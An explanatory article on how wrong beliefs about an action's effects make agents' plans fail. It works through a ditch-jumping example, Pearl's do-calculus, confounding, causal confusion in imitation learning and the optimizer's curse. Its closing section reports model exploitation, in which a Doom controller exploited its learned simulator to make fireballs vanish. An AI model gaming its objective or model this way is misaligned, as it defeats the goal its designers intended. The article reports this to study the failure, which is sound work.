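# How mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions make AI plans fail

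## Agents, world models and the ways a plan can fail

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. A person crossing a field, a chess program, a delivery robot and a government setting economic policy are all agents. An agent that plans predicts what each action would lead to, instead of trying them all out, and takes the one whose predicted result it values most. If those predictions are wrong, an agent with a sensible goal and flawless reasoning may carry out a plan that defeats its own goal, with full confidence, because it predicted that no other plan would do better.

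We can locate such an error by dividing the agent into three parts. The *goal* determines how much the agent values each outcome. The *world model* is whatever the agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It could be a set of equations in a robot, a trained neural network, or a walker's rough sense of how far he can jump. The *planner* searches for the action, or sequence of actions, with the highest predicted value. The distinction is useful because each part can go wrong while the other two are fine. Few real agents have three cleanly separated parts, though, and in a human brain they may be impossible to separate.

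A planner compares predictions and has no other access to the world. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) define planning as choosing, in good time, a set of actions that will move the agent's *internal* world model from its present state to a desired one. The definition doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the predictions are incorrect, they write, "that is a failure of knowledge, not of reasoning". The web page *Unsuccessful agents* adds that a program can have the structure of an agent and still fail to get what it is after. Its example is a program that maximises utility over an "impoverished model class", meaning a range of candidate models none of which comes close to the environment.

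### Beliefs about effects and beliefs about states

A belief about what an action causes differs from an ordinary conditional probability, and the difference is easy to miss. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates it with a barometer. "The barometer reads low" is news about an incoming storm. "I pushed the needle to low" is not. Yet ordinary probability theory has only one event to condition on in both cases, namely that the barometer reads low. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, therefore uses two expressions, with a notation that he and a colleague were already using in 1992:

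- P(y | X = x) is the probability of y after someone *observes* that X has the value x.
- P(y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when someone *holds* X at x by deliberate action.

The second expression can be understood in terms of mechanisms. The world is made up of many small mechanisms, each of which sets some variable from its causes. An action overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest running. Air pressure normally moves the barometer's needle. Moving the needle with a finger cuts that link, so its position no longer carries information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm doesn't change. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), a review for economists, distinguishes the outcomes we would see if X *happened* to equal x from those we would see if we *set* X to x. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025)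 explains that the two differ whenever X and Y share a common cause that nobody has controlled for (a confounder).

Pearl also allows both kinds of condition at once. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y when someone holds X at x and has observed z. This is the form a planning agent needs, since it acts in a particular situation. An *effect belief* is then a belief about

P(outcome | do(action), situation).

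A *state belief* concerns only how things are now, such as "The ground is wet." An *effect belief* concerns what an action will do, such as "If I jump from wet ground, I will probably make it across." An agent can be right about the state and wrong about the effect. For example, it might see the puddles but still believe that wetness makes no difference to a jump, and seeing the ground more clearly would not correct that mistake.

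### A jump over a ditch

Suppose the agent stands at a ditch and wants to be on the other side. A successful jump is worth 10 to it. A fall is worth −20. There is also a detour by a footbridge, safe but slow, worth 6. If the jump succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

The agent has correctly learned that it clears the ditch 95 times in 100 on dry ground. Today it sees that the ground is wet but thinks this is irrelevant, so it keeps p at 0.95. It predicts a value of 8.5 for jumping, which is higher than the detour's 6, so it jumps. On wet ground, however, its foot slips at take-off, so the true probability of clearing the ditch is 0.40 and the true value of jumping is −8. The agent reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but its choice lowered its expected value by 14 points compared with the detour.

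Jumping beats the detour when 30p − 20 exceeds 6, that is, when p is above 26/30, or about 0.87. A model error changes the agent's choice only if it moves the agent's belief about p across this threshold. An agent that believes p is 0.80 when it is really 0.05 is badly wrong about jumping but loses nothing, because it takes the footbridge either way. If the agent believes p is 0.88 when it is really 0.86, it makes the wrong choice despite being almost exactly right about p, though it loses only 0.2 because the jump is worth 5.8 and the detour 6. When an error does change the choice, the expected loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold, and the agent's degree of confidence doesn't affect it. For example, if the true p is 0.40, the agent jumps whether it believes p is 0.88 or 0.99, and the expected loss is the same.

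Errors in the other direction also matter. If the agent believes the probability is 0.50 on dry ground, it walks round and misses out on 2.5 points. People are unlikely to call this a failure because the agent doesn't end up in the ditch.

### Which part was at fault

A passer-by who finds the agent in the ditch might suspect a wrong effect belief. There are at least four rival explanations.

The agent may have had a wrong state belief. It knew that wet ground makes success less likely, but it believed the ground was dry. If the agent assigns probability q to the ground being wet, it estimates its chance of success as 0.95 − 0.55q, which drops below the threshold once q passes roughly 0.15. An agent with correct effect beliefs therefore only has to suspect that the ground is wet to choose the footbridge.

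The agent's goal may instead have been wrong, as judged by its designer or, if the agent is a person, by that person in a calmer moment. Suppose the agent knows the true odds but wants to impress its friends, so it values a successful jump at 50. Jumping is then worth 0.40 × 50 − 0.60 × 20 = 8, which is still better than 6, so the agent jumps.

Poor search is a third possibility. The model contains the correct 0.40, but the planner doesn't search far enough to use it. For example, the planner might score each option by whether the first step leads towards the far bank, and so reject the detour before considering the landing. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) simulate such agents in a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. The agents look only a few steps ahead and estimate the remaining distance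 as if the doors weren't there, so they sometimes use a key too early and lock themselves out permanently.

And then there is bad luck. On dry ground, with every belief correct, the agent still falls one time in twenty.

In principle, we can tell these cases apart by replacing one part of the agent with a correct version, leaving the other parts alone, and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

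| Explanation | Replacement | Choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect belief | 0.40 for a jump from wet ground | Detour |
| Wrong state belief | "The ground is wet" | Detour |
| Wrong goal | A successful jump is worth 10 | Detour |
| Poor search | A planner that follows both options to the end | Detour |
| Bad luck | Nothing left to correct | Jump again |

Because the test changes one part at a time, it can miss faults that hide each other. An agent might believe both that the ground is dry and that wetness doesn't matter. Correcting either belief alone leaves its expectation at 0.95, because the other belief still makes the jump look safe. The agent still jumps, and a careless tester would conclude that neither belief was at fault. In other cases, the agent jumps only because of two errors together. An agent that puts the wet-ground probability at 0.60 and values success at 30 will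 jump (predicted value 10), but correcting either number is enough to make it go round instead, so it makes little sense to ask which error was *the* cause.

### Two experiments that come close to the test

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's beliefs about the effects of their actions from how they played a video game. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and they often crashed. The researchers knew what the players were trying to do, so they searched for the game physics under which the players' inputs would have been close to optimal. The physics they recovered ran slower than the real game, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity.

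The software then replaced each of the player's inputs. It worked out where the craft would have gone under the player's estimated physics, and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that place under the real physics. The player's goal and choices stayed the same, and only the link from action to effect changed. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. The buttons had worked before the change but hadn't done what players expected, and the questionnaire answers reflect this. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that was not statistically significant.

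Some readers may fairly object that this is not a clean replacement test. Twelve people is a small sample, and the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may make any game easier. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that players may know the real physics well enough but plan with a simplified version because they can't compute with the real one at speed. The fault would then lie partly in the search, and the model would be harder to separate from the planner.

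For *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015), Golub, Yu and Chase trained two rhesus monkeys to steer a cursor with the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. The experimenters had written the rule that turned neural activity into cursor movement, so they knew the true effect of every command. They then estimated a second rule, the one the monkeys seemed to assume, and tested whether errors of aim came from random noise or from a mismatch between the two rules. On trials held back from the fitting, mismatch explained roughly 65 per cent of the movement errors. The monkeys were skilled, with success rates near 100 per cent and movement times that averaged under a second. A wrong belief about the effects of actions can therefore persist in an agent that nearly always reaches its target, and show up only as a crooked path. The estimated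 rule is a statistical description, though, and the researchers make no claim about where in the brain it might be located.

### What an observer of the failed act can infer

Both experiments relied on knowing the goal, and the researchers knew where the target was. A passer-by at the ditch knows much less, and the same evidence could support any of the rival explanations.

Zack_M_Davis (2019), in *Stupidity and Dishonesty Explain Each Other Away*, describes the logic of this competition. Two causes may be unrelated in general, but once we know that their common effect has occurred, evidence for one counts against the other. A patient with a sore throat might have flu or mononucleosis, and a positive flu test makes mononucleosis less likely because flu already explains the sore throat. Similarly, someone who says something false may not know better or may be lying. Suppose one speaker in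 ten is ignorant on some point and, independently, one in ten is dishonest. Suppose also that speakers make a false statement if they are ignorant or dishonest, and only then. Given a false statement, the probability that the speaker is ignorant is about 53 per cent. If we then learn that the speaker is dishonest, that probability falls back to 10 per cent.

Just as a dishonest statement can mislead a listener about what the speaker believes, an act can mislead an observer who is wrong about the agent's goal. The agent that believes the jump has a 0.95 chance of success and values success at 10 calculates an expected value of 8.5. The show-off who believes the chance is 0.40 but values success at 50 calculates 8. Both jump, and both have the same actual probability of falling, so an observer can't infer from the jump or its result what each one believed. Anyone who judges the United States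 tariffs of April 2025 by their results alone faces the same ambiguity on a much larger scale.

Watching an agent for longer helps less than one might hope in working out what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. They use "planner" more broadly than above, for everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including false beliefs. They prove that for *any* behaviour and *any* goal, some planner connects the two. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the goal and outputs the behaviour. More surprisingly, they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent wants nothing and just acts as it does. And for any sensible account of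 an agent, there is another, about equally simple, in which it wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

An assumption from outside the behaviour breaks the tie. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), which builds on this result, assumes that an observer who knows both what a person does and how their reasoning goes wrong can work out what they want. Reddy and colleagues instead used known goals to infer beliefs. A single task was still not enough in principle, because every move a player makes fits the belief that any button leads straight to the target. The researchers needed several tasks with different targets to rule that belief out.

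People constantly make such assumptions in daily life and get by. When Alanqary and colleagues showed their maze to 18 participants, the participants recognised which gem an agent was after as soon as it wasted its key, even though they could see that the gem was now out of reach. But they had only three gems to choose from, and the researchers' model of these judgements assumes that agent and observer share the same picture of how the maze works, so it leaves out mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions. It is safe to assume that the man at the ditch didn't want to fall, but assumptions about an agent's goal become less safe as the agent has more to gain from hiding it.

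### Senses of "stupidity"

Zack_M_Davis uses "stupidity" loosely, for whatever keeps an honest person from the right answer. The jumper fits a narrower definition, in which stupidity is failing to reach one's own goal because of a mistaken belief about an action's effects. This is separate from general intelligence, so a brilliant planner can still be stupid in this sense about wet grass. Other writers use the word quite differently.

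The economic historian Carlo Cipolla, in *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity* (1976), defines a stupid person as someone who causes losses to others while gaining nothing and possibly losing as well. A jumper who hurts only himself is therefore not stupid by this definition.

Kant, as Golob reads him in *A New Theory of Stupidity*, took stupidity to be a lack of judgement, the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. His examples are learned people, such as a physician who knows many rules but can't apply them to the patient in front of him. A jumper who lacks judgement knows that slippery ground ruins a take-off but fails to recognise that this bank is slippery. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, also finds in Kant a stupidity of understanding, in which the person lacks the concepts themselves.

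Golob's theory is close to that second kind. He defines people as stupid relative to a goal when they pursue it with a concept that undermines it, because they have no better concept or can barely use the one they have. His example, provided the history is accurate, is the British commander Douglas Haig, who supposedly understood the trenches of the First World War in terms of cavalry warfare. Like the narrow sense, this definition measures failure against the agent's own aims. But Golob distinguishes stupidity from error, and the jumper at the ditch has all the concepts he needs (wet, dry, jump, slip) but has one number wrong. Golob would call that an error, and would call a jumper stupid only if he had no concept of grip.

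## Where wrong beliefs about actions come from

The agent at the ditch believes it has a 0.95 chance of getting across from wet ground, but the true chance is 0.40. A programmer may have written a rule for jumping and left out the state of the ground. Or the agent may have counted other people's jumps, copied a skilled jumper, or practised by itself through a dry summer. These origins are worth distinguishing because more data corrects only some of the errors they produce.

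### Rules that leave something out

Early planning programs got their effect beliefs from rules that people wrote by hand. A rule for jumping might look like this:

- Action: jump.
- Preconditions: the agent is on the near bank, and the ditch is less than two metres wide.
- Effect: the agent is on the far bank.

The planner checks an action's preconditions and, if they are true, predicts its effect. Suppose the programmer had only watched jumps from dry ground. Those jumps fit both "a jump carries the agent across" and "a jump from dry ground carries the agent across", and the programmer wrote down the shorter rule. The two rules make different predictions only on wet ground, so the jumps the programmer watched could not show which rule was right.

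Adding "the ground is dry" to the preconditions fixes this failure. But the bank must also be firm, the agent's laces tied and its rucksack not too heavy, and the list has no obvious end. The computer scientist John McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription*. He encountered it while working out how a program he had proposed in 1960 could use logical deduction to decide what to do. For example, a rowboat gets its passengers across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Anyone can think of another requirement, and the rule becomes almost unusable long before it is complete.

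McCarthy's answer was to replace the list with a single condition, that *nothing prevents* the action. For the jump, this gives

∀s [ ¬∃z prevents(z, jump, s) → across(result(jump, s)) ],

or in words, if there is nothing in situation s that prevents a jump, the agent is across after jumping. Separate statements specify what can prevent it, for example that wet ground does. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those it can derive from the facts it has. McCarthy calls this assumption circumscription. Unlike a deduction in ordinary logic, its conclusion can disappear when a new fact arrives. A program that has the statement about wet ground expects to get across until it learns of the puddles, and then drops the expectation.

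Without that statement, however, the program records the puddles but doesn't infer that they are an obstacle, so it jumps. Circumscription makes the rule usable but can't supply missing knowledge about effects. McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it is a conjecture. A program may act on the conjecture at once or look for more facts first.

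McCarthy doubts that a probability could replace the missing list of obstacles, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of the sea monster that might swallow the boat, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. In practice, a measured success rate does account for unlisted obstacles, as long as they turn up about as often as they did during the measuring. The agent's 0.95 already allows for gusts and loose laces, but it is wrong when an obstacle that was absent from the measurements is certain to be present.

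Rules can leave out effects as well as preconditions. The difficulty of representing an action's indirect consequences is called the *ramification problem*. Planners commonly assume that anything a rule doesn't list stays as it was, because listing everything a jump leaves unchanged would be impractical. But suppose the take-off breaks away the edge of the near bank and widens the gap. A programmer who has watched only single crossings would conclude that a jump changes only the jumper's position. An agent that uses this rule to plan to jump over, fetch a ball and jump back will assume the gap is still its old width, so its plan fails at the second jump.

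### Counting other people's jumps

An agent can also learn its effect beliefs from records. Suppose it finds a log of 100 jumps over this ditch, 95 from dry ground and 5 from wet. The expected number of successes is 95 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.40 = 92.25, so about 92 of the jumps succeed, and the agent concludes that a jump works about 92 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of all days are wet. If the agent jumps on a day picked at random, its chance is

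0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675.

The walkers in the log looked at the ground before deciding and mostly jumped when it was dry, so wetness influenced both the choice to jump and the result. This is *confounding*. The 92 per cent was counted correctly, and it is still a good forecast for those walkers if they keep choosing when to jump in the same way. But it is too high for an agent that jumps without looking, which succeeds 67.5 per cent of the time. The error changes the agent's decision, because at 92 per cent the jump seems to be worth about 7.7, more than the footbridge's 6, but at 67.5 per cent it is worth 0.25.

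If the log includes the state of the ground, the agent can correct the figure with Pearl's adjustment formula. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators* (2020) writes it out for a single recorded confounder W, and for the jump it becomes

P(across | do(jump)) = Σ_w P(across | jump, W = w) · P(W = w).

The agent weights the success rate on each kind of ground by how common that ground is on *all* days, which gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.675. The raw figure of 92 per cent comes from weighting the same two rates by how common each kind of ground is among the *jumps*, 0.95 and 0.05.

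The formula works only with the right variables. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls a variable admissible if adjusting for it gives the true effect. Suppose the log covers 200 days, half of them wet, and also records whether each walker came home with muddy trousers, which happens only after a fall. About 8 walkers fell, so trousers were clean on about 192 days. Every jumper with clean trousers got across and no jumper with muddy ones did, so adjusting for mud gives jumping an estimated success rate of about 192/200, or 96 per cent, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted estimate. Mud results from the jump and does not influence the decision to jump. Pearl's back-door criterion (1993), a graphical test for choosing the variables, excludes such consequences.

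The wet-ground rate is also based on only five jumps, so one more or one fewer lucky landing would change it by 20 percentage points and the adjusted figure by 10. If the walkers had never jumped from wet ground, the agent would have no value to put into the formula.

Without a record of whether the ground was wet, the agent can't make the correction. A second world in which wetness makes no difference and every jump has a 92.25 per cent chance of success would produce the same log of jumps and results, however many years the log covered. Yet jumping on a random day would succeed 92 per cent of the time in that world and 67.5 per cent in this one. The agent can't work out from the log which world it is in, but it can set limits on the success rate. The walkers jumped on 100 of the 200 days. If every jump on the other 100 days would have failed, the success rate over all days would be about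 46 per cent, and if every one would have succeeded, about 96. The agent should prefer the jump only if the rate is at least about 87 per cent, which lies between those limits, so it can't decide from the log alone.

*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives the general result that the data usually don't determine an action's effect when a common cause of the action and the outcome is unobserved. Sometimes, though, variables correlated with the hidden cause, such as rain gauge readings from the next village, can stand in for it. Another method, front-door adjustment, uses a recorded intermediate step that transmits the action's whole effect and that the hidden cause influences only through the action. For the jump, a slip at take-off can't serve as this step because wet ground causes slips directly.

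The agent could avoid this problem by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to jump. Its choices would then be independent of the weather, and its unadjusted success rate would approach 67.5 per cent even if it never recorded whether the ground was wet. But that rate is an average over wet and dry days. The ground is wet this morning, so the agent needs the success rate for wet ground, which is 40 per cent.

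### Copying an expert

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of from a log of successes and failures. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest method, a neural network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation, and the robot then does what the network predicts. Such a network (a *policy*) needn't explicitly predict what an action leads to. It typically misidentifies what made the expert act, but this mistake has the same origin as the 92 per cent. In both cases, a common cause links two things in the record, and the link breaks when a different agent starts choosing the actions.

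de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. The network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian instead, and drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the confounder, since it causes both the expert's braking and the light.

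To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on five standard tasks: getting a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot and playing three Atari games. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Despite having more information, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse than the other, even though it was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't trained on.

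The extra input was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than a network that wasn't. But when the two networks drove, the one given the path covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though with a wide spread).

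Their remedy was to let the learner experiment. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, where each subset represents a guess about which inputs cause the expert's actions. They then ran it with different subsets, recorded each run's total reward, and used a regression to estimate which inputs to keep. For the hill car and the hopping robot, tens of runs closed most of the gap, and the inputs it kept were the true causes. But n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, and the method works best when each input represents one separate feature of the scene, so they first had to compress the game images to 30 or 50 numbers. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), the encoded images have 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset.

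*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) singled out the most common form of the mistake, in which the policy repeats its previous action. For example, in *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. Its typical error was 0.02 metres per second on recordings it hadn't seen, but in flight it failed all 60 missions. Lee then swapped the policy's inputs, one at a time, for those from another moment. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the command by 0.01 metres per second, while swapping the last command changed it by 0.85, so the policy was barely using the camera. When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the policy copied the drone's measured speed instead. Further training, in which an expert labelled situations the policy had got into, brought success to 21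 per cent, but a second round made things worse. This is one developer's preprint, with one training run per recipe and no real drone, but the swap test shows directly which input the policy depended on.

Other recent work suggests that long histories cause trouble less generally than the early results implied. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for robot arms, varying the amount of history, the amount of data and the network design. With a suitable design and enough demonstrations, long histories often did little harm, and some tasks were impossible without them. The team suspects that failures come from overfitting to too few demonstrations, and notes that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains them in this type of policy. A shortage of data is a less convincing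 explanation for the failure of Lee's drone, which had millions of frames. Removing history can also cause failures, because a robot with a short memory can keep repeating the same failing motion.

Features other than past actions can also cause this confusion. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls tended to go with a white background. The robot learned to rely on the background, so it sometimes pulled sideways when it shouldn't have and brought the top book down. It succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, its success rate rose to 84 per cent.

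### New conditions and coarse models

An agent can make its own jumps, choose the days at random, record every result and still misjudge its chances in October. Suppose it jumps 100 times during a dry summer and gets across 95 times. The standard error of its estimated success rate is about two percentage points, so it has good reason to be confident about jumping in dry conditions. But the standard error reflects only chance variation among summer jumps, and it would be just as small if wet ground halved the chance of success. Another thousand summer jumps would shrink it further without bringing the estimate any closer to 0.40, the success rate on wet October ground.

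Large robot datasets have the same weakness. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on more than a million robot episodes pooled from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's part of the data. To reproduce the problem on a real arm, the researchers trained a policy on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy tended to do the task it had seen from that position instead of the one it was told to do, and it succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75 per cent.

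The extra demonstrations helped because they broke the link between camera and task. In a simulated version, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, and success fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces reliance on such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a training method that beats its strongest rival by 11 points on a test of visual robustness but still fails in nearly a third of trials.

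Sometimes the agent's model cannot represent a fact that changes what an action does. McCarthy's example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A standard computer solution describes each situation with three digits, the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. This works well for searching, but the digits cannot express added facts, such as that the boat leaks or that there is a bridge a mile upstream.

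A jumper whose model has only the actions "jump" and "walk round" can store only one success rate for jumping. That rate will settle near 92 per cent if it learns from the walkers' log and near 67.5 per cent if it jumps on random days. Neither rate is right on any given day, because the chance of success depends on whether it is wet or dry. Even with the better estimate of 67.5 per cent, the jumper always takes the footbridge and earns 6, whereas an agent that can tell wet from dry would jump on dry days and average 7.25. The jumper's model is *misspecified* because it can't represent the difference between wet and dry days, so further crossings can only refine the average.

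### Can a passive learner find out what actions do?

Some critics of machine learning generalize the argument about the walkers' log. Data that only record what happened show which things occur together, but many causal explanations can fit the same pattern. These critics conclude that a system learning mainly from text or recordings, without acting, should learn correlations and not effects. They are right about a log that records jumps and results but not the ground, as the two worlds with identical logs show.

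Text, however, also contains reports of experiments. Someone who reads "we tossed a coin each morning, and on wet days we got across 40 times in 100" can learn the effect of jumping from wet ground without running the experiment. Text also contains many sentences like "92 out of 100 walkers make it", so a system that learns from both has to work out whether a statement reports an experiment or only an observation. Sceptics reply that such a system only repeats causal knowledge that people put into the text, and so can't be expected to handle a causal relation that nobody has described.

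In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn to discover causal links by imitating an expert. They built artificial systems of five variables, with different causal links in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as high as possible. The network learned only from recordings of this expert, in which variable D never affected variable E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had worked best or relying on correlations.

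So a passive learner can pick up a method for finding out effects, even for causal links it has never seen. This result depended on a practically unlimited supply of recordings from an expert who experimented flawlessly, and the network had to be able to intervene when tested. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could apply experimental strategies to new cases. However, its prompt included worked examples with explanations and reasoning, so this is weaker evidence about what it would do without such examples.

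Another reply is that many systems don't stay passive. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and *Improving Robustness to Out-of-Distribution States in Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a way to explore causes through millions of interactions. The walkers' log misled the agent because the walkers saw the condition of the ground but didn't record it. An agent that makes its own choices can avoid this problem if it stores its inputs, because everything that influences its choices comes through those inputs and it can adjust for them. But trial and error teaches it only about the actions it tries in the conditions it meets, so a summer of practice on dry ground doesn't teach it what happens on wet ground.

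In the jumper's case, the decisive experiment is to jump from wet ground, which ends in the ditch six times out of ten. Practising the take-off on flat wet grass would be safer, but the agent will think of that only if it already suspects that grip matters.

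## How planning amplifies a model's errors

A planner picks actions by their predicted value. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its value, so the action the planner picks is more likely than the others to be overestimated. This happens even if the model overestimates and underestimates actions equally often. An agent that picked actions at random would find some better than predicted and others worse.

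### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares ten actions that are all truly worth 0. It estimates each value separately, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the action with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average, so it overestimates the value of its choice by that amount on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It was already familiar from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the work on auctions back to 1971.

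The true values don't have to be equal. Let μᵢ be the true value of action i, let Vᵢ be an unbiased estimate of it, and let c be the action with the highest estimate. Then

E[V_c] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ_c].

The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, so on average it is at least that action's true value. The chosen action's true value can't exceed the best action's. So on average the planner gets no more than it predicted, and it gets less whenever errors can change which action has the highest estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

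The gap grows with the number of options. Based on the figures in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, it is 0.85 standard errors for three equal options, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 2.51 for a hundred. The gap is also proportional to the standard error, so doubling the error doubles the gap, while going from ten options to a hundred raises it by less than two thirds.

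Disappointment comes with a loss only when the overrated action displaces a better one whose value the agent estimates accurately. If all ten actions are worth 0, it doesn't matter which one the planner takes. At the ditch, the better action is the footbridge, worth 6. Suppose that the ground is wet, that every take-off spot along the bank gives the true 0.40 chance of getting across, and that the agent has a record of five jumps from each spot and takes each recorded success rate at face value. Four successes out of five give 0.80, short of the 0.87 at which jumping beats the footbridge, so the agent jumps only if it finds a spot with a perfect record. The chance that any one spot has a perfect record is 0.40⁵, or about 1 per cent.

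| Spots the agent compares | Chance that it finds a perfect record and jumps | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 64% | −3.0 |

The records are equally sparse in every row, and only the number of spots compared increases. An agent that looks at one spot nearly always takes the footbridge, but one that compares a hundred usually finds a spot where five people happened to be lucky, and jumps there.

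A wider search would be useful if some options really were better than others, and the differences were large compared with the model's errors. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors when the options are truly equal. If their true values lie one standard error apart, the planner picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. At three standard errors apart, it picks the best 98 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

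*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent already believes that jumps from wet ground succeed 40 per cent of the time, and gives this belief the weight of ten earlier jumps. Five successes out of five then raise its estimate to 9/15, or 0.60, and it takes the footbridge. One reader of that essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior belief to use. In the ditch example, an agent that starts from the dry-ground rate of 0.95, with the same weight, ends up at 0.97 and jumps. The remedy removes the bias from selection, but it can't repair a wrong belief about an action's effects that the agent held from the start.

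Selection can also do harm when the data contain no random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a decision-maker chooses the size of a treatment between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is best at some size t₀. The model is misspecified but accurate where the data lie. Optimization selects a treatment away from the data, for which the model predicts (1 + t₀)/2 of the best achievable outcome but the true outcome is zero. If t₀ is 0.9, for example, the decision-maker expects 95 per cent of the best outcome and gets nothing.

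### Exploiting a learned simulator

Modern planners often search inside a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The network can be wrong about many situations, and a planner can test thousands of action sequences against it in seconds. The planner therefore tends to choose sequences whose value the network overestimates, which is called *model exploitation*.

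*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario in the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a network on them to predict what would happen next, and then trained a small controller using only the game as the network simulated it. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that worked only in the simulated game. It kept the monsters from ever shooting, and even when a fireball had begun to form, the right movement made it vanish.

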